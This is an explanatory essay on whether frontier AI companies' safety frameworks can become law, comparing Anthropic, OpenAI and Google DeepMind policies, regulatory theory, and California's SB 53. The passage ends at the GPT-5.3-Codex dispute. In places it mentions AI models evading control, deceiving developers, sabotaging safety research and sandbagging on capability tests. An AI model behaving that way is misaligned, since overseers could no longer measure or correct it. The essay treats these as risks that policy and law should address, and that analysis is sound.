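# Can the Internal Governance Frameworks of AI Developers Serve as a Basis for Regulation?

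## The question and the kinds of regulation involved

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, ranging from routines that monitor its models to a board committee. The signatories added that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Codifying here means turning all or part of a voluntary company rule into a legal duty.

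The accord itself creates no such duty. It is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported, and on the law firm Crowell & Moring's reading in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories do not back immediate legislation either. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, however, have started to give company safety rules legal force. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws. Khan (2026) examined that plan in detail in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

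Can rules that AI companies wrote for themselves serve as the basis for rules that the state enforces? That depends on the kind of regulation and on what "basis" means.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, using computation as a proxy for capability because it is easier to establish. A developer's written policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them is commonly called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and it required stricter protections before the company went further with models that had more dangerous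 abilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each was to decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. No government could force a company that missed the deadline to publish, so the Seoul commitments, like the promises the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023, depended on the companies' concern for their reputations.

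### How a state can regulate a risk

Long before AI, regulators had to deal with firms that knew their own business better than the state did and didn't fully share the public's interest in safety. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted the usual regulatory approaches by whether the state steps in when the firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out.

A *prescriptive rule* states the measure a firm must take, such as washing the floors at fixed times. An inspector can check it easily, and the firm knows what it must do. But whoever writes the rule has to know the right measure for every plant. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, described Australian meat packers who faced conflicting demands from two authorities. One wanted the floors washed regularly for hygiene, and the other wanted them dry because people with sharp tools were walking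 on them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, observed that prescriptive rules suit problems with a single solution that fits everybody.

A *performance standard* specifies a result and lets the regulated firm choose how to achieve it. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, sets limits for *Salmonella* in meat, and a plant may meet them however it likes. This works only if someone can measure the result in time. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the department cannot rely on these limits alone, because laboratories test a small number of samples and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results are back.

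*Management-based regulation* requires a firm to plan and manage its own risks, and leaves the choice of measures largely to the firm. The standard example is the food-safety system HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), which the Department of Agriculture made compulsory for meat and poultry processors in 1996. The firm first lists what could go wrong at each stage of processing. It then finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets its own limit for each point, and decides how often to check. It must also keep records and include in its plan what it will do when a check fails. Inspectors may look at the plan and records and take their own samples.

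*Prior approval* means that a firm may not begin until an authority has agreed, as with medicines. It can be combined with the other forms of regulation, since the authority can ask for a particular design, a test result or a management plan before approving. It delays firms, especially when outsiders may object. According to figures Braithwaite cites, the Atomic Energy Commission in 1973 took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a US nuclear plant if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party had full standing in the proceedings.

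Finally, *liability* makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, as when a diner who falls ill sues the restaurant. Coglianese and Crum see an advantage in this for AI, because nobody has to foresee how a model will fail. But by then the harm has already happened, and a court has to decide who caused it (the developer, the supplier of the training data, the firm that adapted the model, or the user). Causation is also hard to establish for food. Coglianese and Lazer argue that food processors have too little reason of their own to take all the precautions they should, because investigators can seldom trace an infection back to one plant.

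In practice these forms mix. The Department of Agriculture runs HACCP and the *Salmonella* limits side by side.

### When it makes sense to regulate a firm's management

Coglianese and Lazer give two conditions under which management-based regulation has the strongest case.

1. The regulated firms differ widely, so that no single prescribed measure suits them all. Differences over time count as well as differences between firms: an industry of a few similar companies still meets the condition if its technology keeps changing.
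2. The regulator finds it hard or very expensive to measure the results it cares about. Where it can measure them cheaply, a performance standard is usually the better choice.

Coglianese has since argued, with Crum, that AI models with many uses call for this kind of regulation.

A legislature can use the two conditions to decide when to consider the approach, but they don't guarantee that it works, because a firm can write a poor plan, or write a good one and ignore it. So Coglianese and Lazer also ask whether the law should require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. In their model, *C* is what planning costs the firm, and *M* is what the firm gains or loses by carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so beforehand it has only an expectation, *E(M)*. Without regulation, it plans if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns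 out to be positive.

If firms think planning is a waste of money but carrying out the plan would be profitable, the state need only require them to plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this reasoning. Firms must analyse their use of the chemicals and draw up a plan to reduce it, but they don't have to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported that they had carried out at least some of the planned projects. If neither planning nor carrying out the plan is profitable, the state has to require both and check both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case, and they give food safety as an example.

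A law that only requires firms to carry out the plans they choose to make can discourage them from planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a one-in-ten chance that planning will reveal a change worth a million dollars to it. The expected gain is 100,000 dollars, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend two million dollars on it, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of 100,000 dollars, even before the cost of planning. The firm then does better not to plan, or to plan and hide what it finds. A law that holds companies to their own voluntary documents gives them the same reason to put less in them, unless it also makes the documents mandatory and the reasoning behind them visible.

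All of this assumes a regulator that can tell good planning from bad and impose a meaningful penalty. Coglianese warned in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that firms may take such duties seriously at first but later treat them as rote paperwork.

### Enforced self-regulation

Two decades before Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the criminologist Braithwaite had proposed a more demanding arrangement, which he called "enforced self-regulation". The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax, and citizens' groups may comment before it decides. The company then pays for its own inspectors, and the government's inspectors mainly make sure that the company's are independent and tough. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. The agency can approve only rules that meet minimum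 standards set by the legislature.

Braithwaite started from the premise that the state cannot afford to inspect enough. The US association of securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year, unannounced, and usually stayed for more than a week. The government sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. These figures measure how much inspecting gets done, and Braithwaite did not take them as proof of good faith. He wrote that companies may be more capable than the government of regulating their own conduct without being more willing to do it, which is why his proposal includes the approval and the penalties.

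He also thought that rules written for one company could be more precise than rules written for all companies. He gave the example of company accounts. Many countries required accounts to be "true and fair", which is so vague that a defendant could always find an expert to vouch for its methods. A detailed code for every business from a corner shop to a bank would have been unworkable. But if each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency ratified them, a breach would be easy to recognise.

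Coglianese and Lazer treat enforced self-regulation as closely related to what they call management-based regulation. The schemes differ in whether the agency must approve a firm's plan and whether the firm must follow it. HACCP requires firms to follow their plans but not to wait for approval. The Massachusetts law does not require firms to follow their plans. Braithwaite wanted to require both approval and compliance, which would give the agency much more work, because it would have to judge each company's rules on their merits and argue with companies that held out for weak ones. With only a handful of frontier developers, the agency would have few sets of rules to read, but judging them would be hard.

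### Three meanings of "basis"

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that, before releasing a model, it will test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. That promise could become the basis for regulation in at least three ways.

1. *The law copies the text.* The legislature takes the promise out of the framework and makes it a duty for every frontier developer. From then on it binds companies that never promised anything of the sort, and the company that first wrote it can no longer change it.
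2. *The law obliges companies to have a framework and obey it.* A statute of this kind is a framework law: it requires a developer to write, publish and obey its own safety framework. The company must run the test because its own document contains the promise. A competitor with a vaguer document owes less. And the company may be able to revise the promise, depending on what the statute demands of revisions.
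3. *The regulator uses company practice as evidence.* Officials study the tests that companies run, what they cost and what they catch, and then write a rule of their own. The result is an externally designed rule, one whose substance comes from a legislature, regulator or court and not from the regulated company. The framework has no legal force here, though it may have shown that a test is feasible.

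Braithwaite's article gives a good example of using company practice as evidence. A presidential commission had found that one American coal company had 21 injuries causing lost workdays for every 200,000 hours worked in its underground mines, while another had 3. Five of the twenty largest producers had rates below 6. Braithwaite suggested that legislators could use those five as the standard for other producers without copying any company's safety manual.

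An argument for one of these arrangements can easily be mistaken for an argument for another. The argument that companies understand their models best supports letting them write their own frameworks and having officials study what they do, but it gives much weaker support for imposing one company's framework on all the others. Similarly, companies' ability to weaken their own documents is an objection to framework laws, but it has little bearing on a rule that officials wrote themselves, even if they learned from company practice.

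The "steps" in the accord's sentence about codification are instructions to set up controls and have somebody check them, without any standard for which controls are good enough. If Congress copied them into a statute, each company would still fill in most of the content, and the statute would work much like a framework law. A company's own words could also bind it without a statute. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a signatory for breaking its public promise.

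## What company safety frameworks contain, and which parts could be written as law

Any legislature that uses a safety framework has to start from its wording, and each company writes its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

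The document that legally binds a company may be separate from its voluntary safety framework. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May for California and the European Union. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. A voluntary framework can therefore commit a company to more than the document a regulator enforces.

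### From a list of risks to a release

All three companies begin with a short list of dangers. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. To be listed, a danger must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen, and tests must be able to measure the AI ability that would lead to it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not be achievable with older tools, such as those available in 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

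Google DeepMind also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic lists chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in sensitive settings, and automated research. Its table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks.

For each danger the company then sets one or more capability thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for severe harm, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

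Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release outside the company. It assesses a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the reasoning in the earlier assessment. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to warn the company before a model reaches that level. The testers also try to give the model the tools and computing power that a determined user would, since a model tested without them can look weaker than it is.

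Safeguards come in two kinds. One limits what users can get out of the model, for example with filters, identity checks and account monitoring. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief who has them can remove the filters. For weight security, Google DeepMind uses a numbered scale from RAND, an American research institute. DeepMind recommends a level slightly above 2 for models that cross its weapons or cyber thresholds, and level 4 for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams.

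The frameworks differ in how much detail they give about who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's governance section is one paragraph long and names no person or committee.

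After release, the companies keep monitoring their models and update their assessments. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must state where its practice departed from the previous report. The companies also revise the frameworks themselves. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four since May 2024.

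Some of these parts are more common than others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve address accountability and how the company will update the policy. Nine cover how often the company will evaluate models, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven deal with bringing out a model's full abilities in testing. METR lists no halting conditions for Naver, Cohere, Amazon or xAI. It includes Anthropic among the eight, although in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause when safeguards fall short.

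A legislator can use METR's count to see which topics companies already accept as their responsibility, but not how much they promise on each. For example, a paragraph that names nobody can count as covering accountability, just as a page of named duties does.

### Where the companies draw their lines

On biological and chemical weapons, the three frameworks address a similar risk, that a model might help people without much expertise, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model seems to add less when the baseline is later, because more help counts as already available.

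The frameworks differ more in the consequences they set than in their baselines. If a model could help specialists create a new pathogen as bad as the worst known ones, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In the same case, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections (the "ASL-3" package of filters, access controls, attack testing and security) to more kinds of use, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. Separately, it recommends that the whole industry do more, including security at about RAND's level 4, but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

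For AI that speeds up AI research, the companies have tried to use numbers. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress, if automation is a plausible cause. In its example, developers normally triple their computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or a jump of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind asks whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

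So if AI tripled the pace of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold and fall short of OpenAI's measure of speed, while Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. Anthropic's threshold is a number, but it still left a case unresolved until the company revised it in July 2026. In that case, AI tools might speed up research a great deal while other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

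The year's clearest threshold determination concerned cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra does meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction, if it has suitable tools and access.

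Google DeepMind's cyber threshold instead depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". A model that works without guidance could add little harm because defenders use it too, and a model that a skilled attacker directs at every step could add a great deal. Anthropic would classify a model like Astra by its other abilities, since its table has no cyber threshold. "Critical" is thus a finding under one company's rules, and a law that attached duties to each company's own labels would treat similar models differently.

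### Three tests for a clause

A clause can be sensible safety practice and still make poor law. Three questions help to sort them.

1. *Observable*: can an outsider tell whether the company obeyed the clause?
2. *Determinate*: would two readers with the same facts reach the same answer?
3. *General*: does the clause fit companies other than its author?

If a legislature wants to copy a clause for the whole industry, the answer to all three questions must be yes. Under a framework law, a clause doesn't have to suit every company, because each company answers only for its own text. Officials who study company practice to write their own rule mainly need to be able to observe that practice.

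| Part of the framework | Observable | Determinate | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Yes, once published | Yes for named risks; no for a duty to look for unknown ones | Partly: all three cover biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research, two cover cyberattacks, one covers manipulation |
| Capability thresholds | Only with access to test results | Rarely: "significantly help", "severe scale" | The dangers are shared, but some thresholds refer to the company's own staff |
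| Model evaluation | Yes for whether and when it took place; harder for its quality | Yes for timing; no for whether the testers tried hard enough | Mostly |
| Safeguards and security | Partly, and mostly from inside the company | Yes for a named measure; no for "sufficient" protection | Partly: a company that gives away its weights cannot rely on account monitoring |
| Release decision | Yes, if someone signs a record | Yes for who decides; no for whether the risk is "acceptable" | Yes for a duty to name a decision-maker; no for particular company bodies |
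| Monitoring and reporting | Yes for published reports; no for events nobody reports | Only with a deadline and a definition of what to report | Yes |
| Revision | Yes, if old versions stay public | Yes for notice and dates; no for whether a change weakens protection | Yes |

Duties to produce something (a test, a signed decision, a marked-up new version) do much better in this table than duties to be safe enough. Anthropic's promise to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees is highly determinate, but it doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. Google DeepMind's rule that the remaining risk must be "acceptable" does address the danger, but the company concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation. If legislators enacted only the clauses that pass all three tests, the law would mainly require paperwork,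 and Coglianese feared that such duties would become paperwork anyway.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, called the "High" cyber threshold vague. It also objected that the threshold depends on "automating" attacks, when a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates anything. The commentary found it unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

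A statute that required "RAND level 3" would still need someone to write down what level 3 requires, even though security levels look easier to codify because they are numbered. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale for its goals and principles but does not adopt the concrete measures listed under each level. It quotes RAND's warning that those measures are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

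Some clauses would change their meaning if every company had to obey them. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. For one company, this is a judgement about how much difference its own precautions make. If a legislature made it an industry-wide rule, each company's duty would depend on what the others did, and they could all lower their security together without breaking the rule.

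A shared outline is easier to achieve. METR (2025) released a template that any company may use, with sample wording and blank sections. It is based mainly on the European code of practice, and also on the common elements and California's law. METR cautioned that it does not consider the template state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. A legislature could require the outline now, but how strict a framework is would depend mostly on what the company writes in the blank sections.

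Companies give reasons for keeping their commitments general. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more exact, requiring testers, for instance, to use 1 per cent of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. It now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, takes a similar approach. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was working on a framework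 to codify these practices, though it doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

This is a fair reason not to fix a testing method in statute, but a weaker reason to let the developer judge its own argument. Anthropic points out that companies may disagree about what good risk assessment is, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. An outsider can easily see whether a company has written a safety case, but the law can settle whether the case is good enough only if it says who decides.

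### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much the companies' promises commit them to. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They come from a scheme that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. The study supports each of its 780 scores with quotations and reasons, and suggests an improvement for each.

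Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Companies could therefore promise far more than they do without going beyond what some competitor has already promised, but a law that combined the best clause on each topic would still fall well short of the benchmark.

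The shortfall varies by subject. Combined, the best practices score 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20 per cent, so a legislature would have plenty to copy. They score only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers not already on their lists, and all scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. Plans to contain a model that escapes human control mostly described open research questions. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualified the most important steps, including pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded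 that the frameworks may work better as internal company tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

The scores have limits, some of which the study acknowledges. They rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Campos, the lead author of the underlying scheme, also co-wrote the study, so the benchmark is not independent. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and Google DeepMind has revised its own, so the 34 per cent score applies to a text no longer in force. The finding about discretionary wording is easier to check, and Google DeepMind's current framework still often uses "may" and "where appropriate".

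### Rewriting OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level as a statute

The cyber clause in OpenAI's framework is a good one to try writing as law, because it is short, addresses a serious danger and has now been used. It applies if a model, given tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also applies if a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In either case, the company must halt further development until it has specified the standards its safeguards and security controls would have to meet.

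Most readers will understand this well enough, but an inspector could not enforce it yet.

| Words in the clause | What is missing | What a statute would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented" | A test | Which tools, how much computing power and how many attempts the model gets |
| "functional" | A test | What an attack must achieve to count as working |
| "many" | A number | How many systems, out of how many tried |
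| "hardened real-world critical systems" | A test and a decision-maker | A list of systems, and someone to keep it current; testers would need copies, since attacking live systems could do real damage |
| "without human intervention" | A test | Whether a person may restart the model or correct it |
| "halt further development" | A definition | Whether the halt covers safety testing, internal use and work on a successor |
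| "until we have specified" | A decision-maker | Who approves the standard, and whether the company must also meet it before it resumes |

A statutory version might run as follows, with the open choices in brackets.

1. A frontier developer must run the cyber test in Schedule A on each covered model every [number] weeks during training, and again before any internal use or release.
2. A model crosses the threshold if it produces working attacks on previously unknown flaws in at least [number] of the [number] systems in the test, with the listed tools and no human input after the first instruction.
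3. If the developer cannot show that a model is below the threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it.
4. The developer must then stop training and using the model, except for the safety work listed in Schedule B, until [the authority] confirms in writing that its safeguards meet Schedule C.

The third paragraph deals with a situation that OpenAI faced. On 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and on 1 September it declared that Astra had. OpenAI's clause covers a model that has the ability but does not address one that might have it. Between those dates, the company paused only those activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era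 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

OpenAI's clause doesn't say whether the duty to halt development begins when a model has the ability or when the company finds that it does, and the company decides when to make that finding. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI complied. On one reading it did, because no duty arose before the finding, and by then the company had set out the safeguards it required. On another, all development should have stopped unless the standards already existed, because Astra presumably had the ability for some time before 1 September.

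The statutory version removes that ambiguity but has its own problems. It leaves out the second route to "Critical", the new kind of attack, because no fixed test can establish that a strategy is new, so a panel of experts would have to judge it. The threshold number will be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer that knows the test can prepare a model to stay just below it. The model might also underperform without the developer's help. OpenAI's framework lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, as a subject for research, and its suggested response is to find ways around it or assume the worst plausible result. The authority would also have to replace the test systems as models and defences improve.

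The hardest part of writing these commitments into law is making them apply to every developer. OpenAI wrote its halt clause for itself. Google DeepMind recommends a fairly modest level of security for models that cross its cyber threshold, arguing that automated defences can adapt and that stricter protection would probably hold back innovation too much. A legislature that imposed OpenAI's clause on every developer would be siding with OpenAI in a disagreement about the danger, and it would need its own evidence to do so.

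Once the schedules are filled in, little of OpenAI's wording remains. The company contributed the idea that autonomous hacking should trigger a halt, but the state supplies the test, the numbers and the approval, so this is an externally designed rule. It needs an authority with enough staff and expertise to run the test and judge the safeguards. A legislature that has no such authority, or doesn't want to wait for one, can leave the vague words in the company's document and hold the company accountable for following them.

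## US laws that bind a company to its own framework

California lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks and holds them to what they write. In September 2025 it enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It therefore made publishing a framework compulsory. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would also depend on how much care developers took.

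### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 has two tiers. The lower tier covers every frontier developer, including a company that has only started to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, as do those in the original training run. The upper tier covers *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duties, including the duty to have a framework, apply only to large developers.

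The revenue can come from any business, so a conglomerate can qualify as a large developer through its other products, while a young laboratory that spends billions on training but sells very little does not. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no fine under it.

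A risk is catastrophic, in the statute's sense, if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
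- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step seems to fall outside this definition, however much damage it does. The definition is otherwise broad. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, so a framework that used that threshold could miss risks the statute covers.

### What a large developer has to do

A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

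1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
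7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The statute doesn't define "material" or require any notice before the change. The company also doesn't have to show that the new version protects the public as well as the old one did.

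A company must produce a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially changed model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. The company may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify its redactions and keep the full version for five years.

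A developer needs no such report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to third parties. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. How often there is an assessment to summarise also depends on the developer, because its own framework governs how it assesses internal use.

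Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, so a company might not have to report the theft of its best model if nobody had yet been hurt. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

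Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, so the statute also protects employees who report problems. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

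A large developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed a million dollars per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so if a company skips the same test for five models, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or five.

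No agency approves the frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the statute's definitions of who is covered, but neither has the power to reject a weak framework. Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation relied on that power to stop companies from writing themselves easy rules.

### Why a weak framework can be lawful

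SB 53 specifies which topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much protection to provide. Two hypothetical large developers illustrate the consequences.

Alder's framework requires outside biologists to spend four weeks before each release testing whether the model could help somebody make a weapon, and it bars Alder from releasing the model until they finish. Suppose a competitor announces a launch, and Alder's chief executive releases the new model after three weeks of testing. The biologists finish a week later and find nothing wrong, and nobody is harmed. Alder has still failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to a million dollars.

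Birch's framework also covers all ten topics. On thresholds, Birch writes that its scientists will judge each model in the light of current knowledge. It will involve third parties where it finds this useful, and the chief executive may approve any release after considering the assessment. Birch therefore keeps every promise in its framework when its staff test a new model for one afternoon, the chief executive reads their note, and the company releases the model that evening.

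Alder's model went through far more testing than Birch's, but only Alder has broken the law. Releasing after three weeks would have been lawful if Alder had first changed "four weeks" to "a suitable period" in its framework, and then published the new text with its reasons within 30 days.

The attorney general could argue that Birch has failed to publish a "compliant document" because a few vague sentences do not describe how a company approaches a topic. This argument might work against an empty framework, but it would be hard to use against one that clearly describes a lax procedure. Birch also has to be truthful. Its transparency report must disclose that no outside evaluators took part, and customers, journalists and investors can compare that with Alder's report. They may press Birch to test for longer, but the statute gives nobody the power to require it.

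A company's lawyers will also notice the difference between Alder and Birch, because exact promises expose a company to penalties in a way that vague ones rarely do. SB 53 weakens the incentive that Coglianese and Lazer described by requiring large developers to have a framework, but a developer can still lower its legal risk by writing a less specific one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's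 new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

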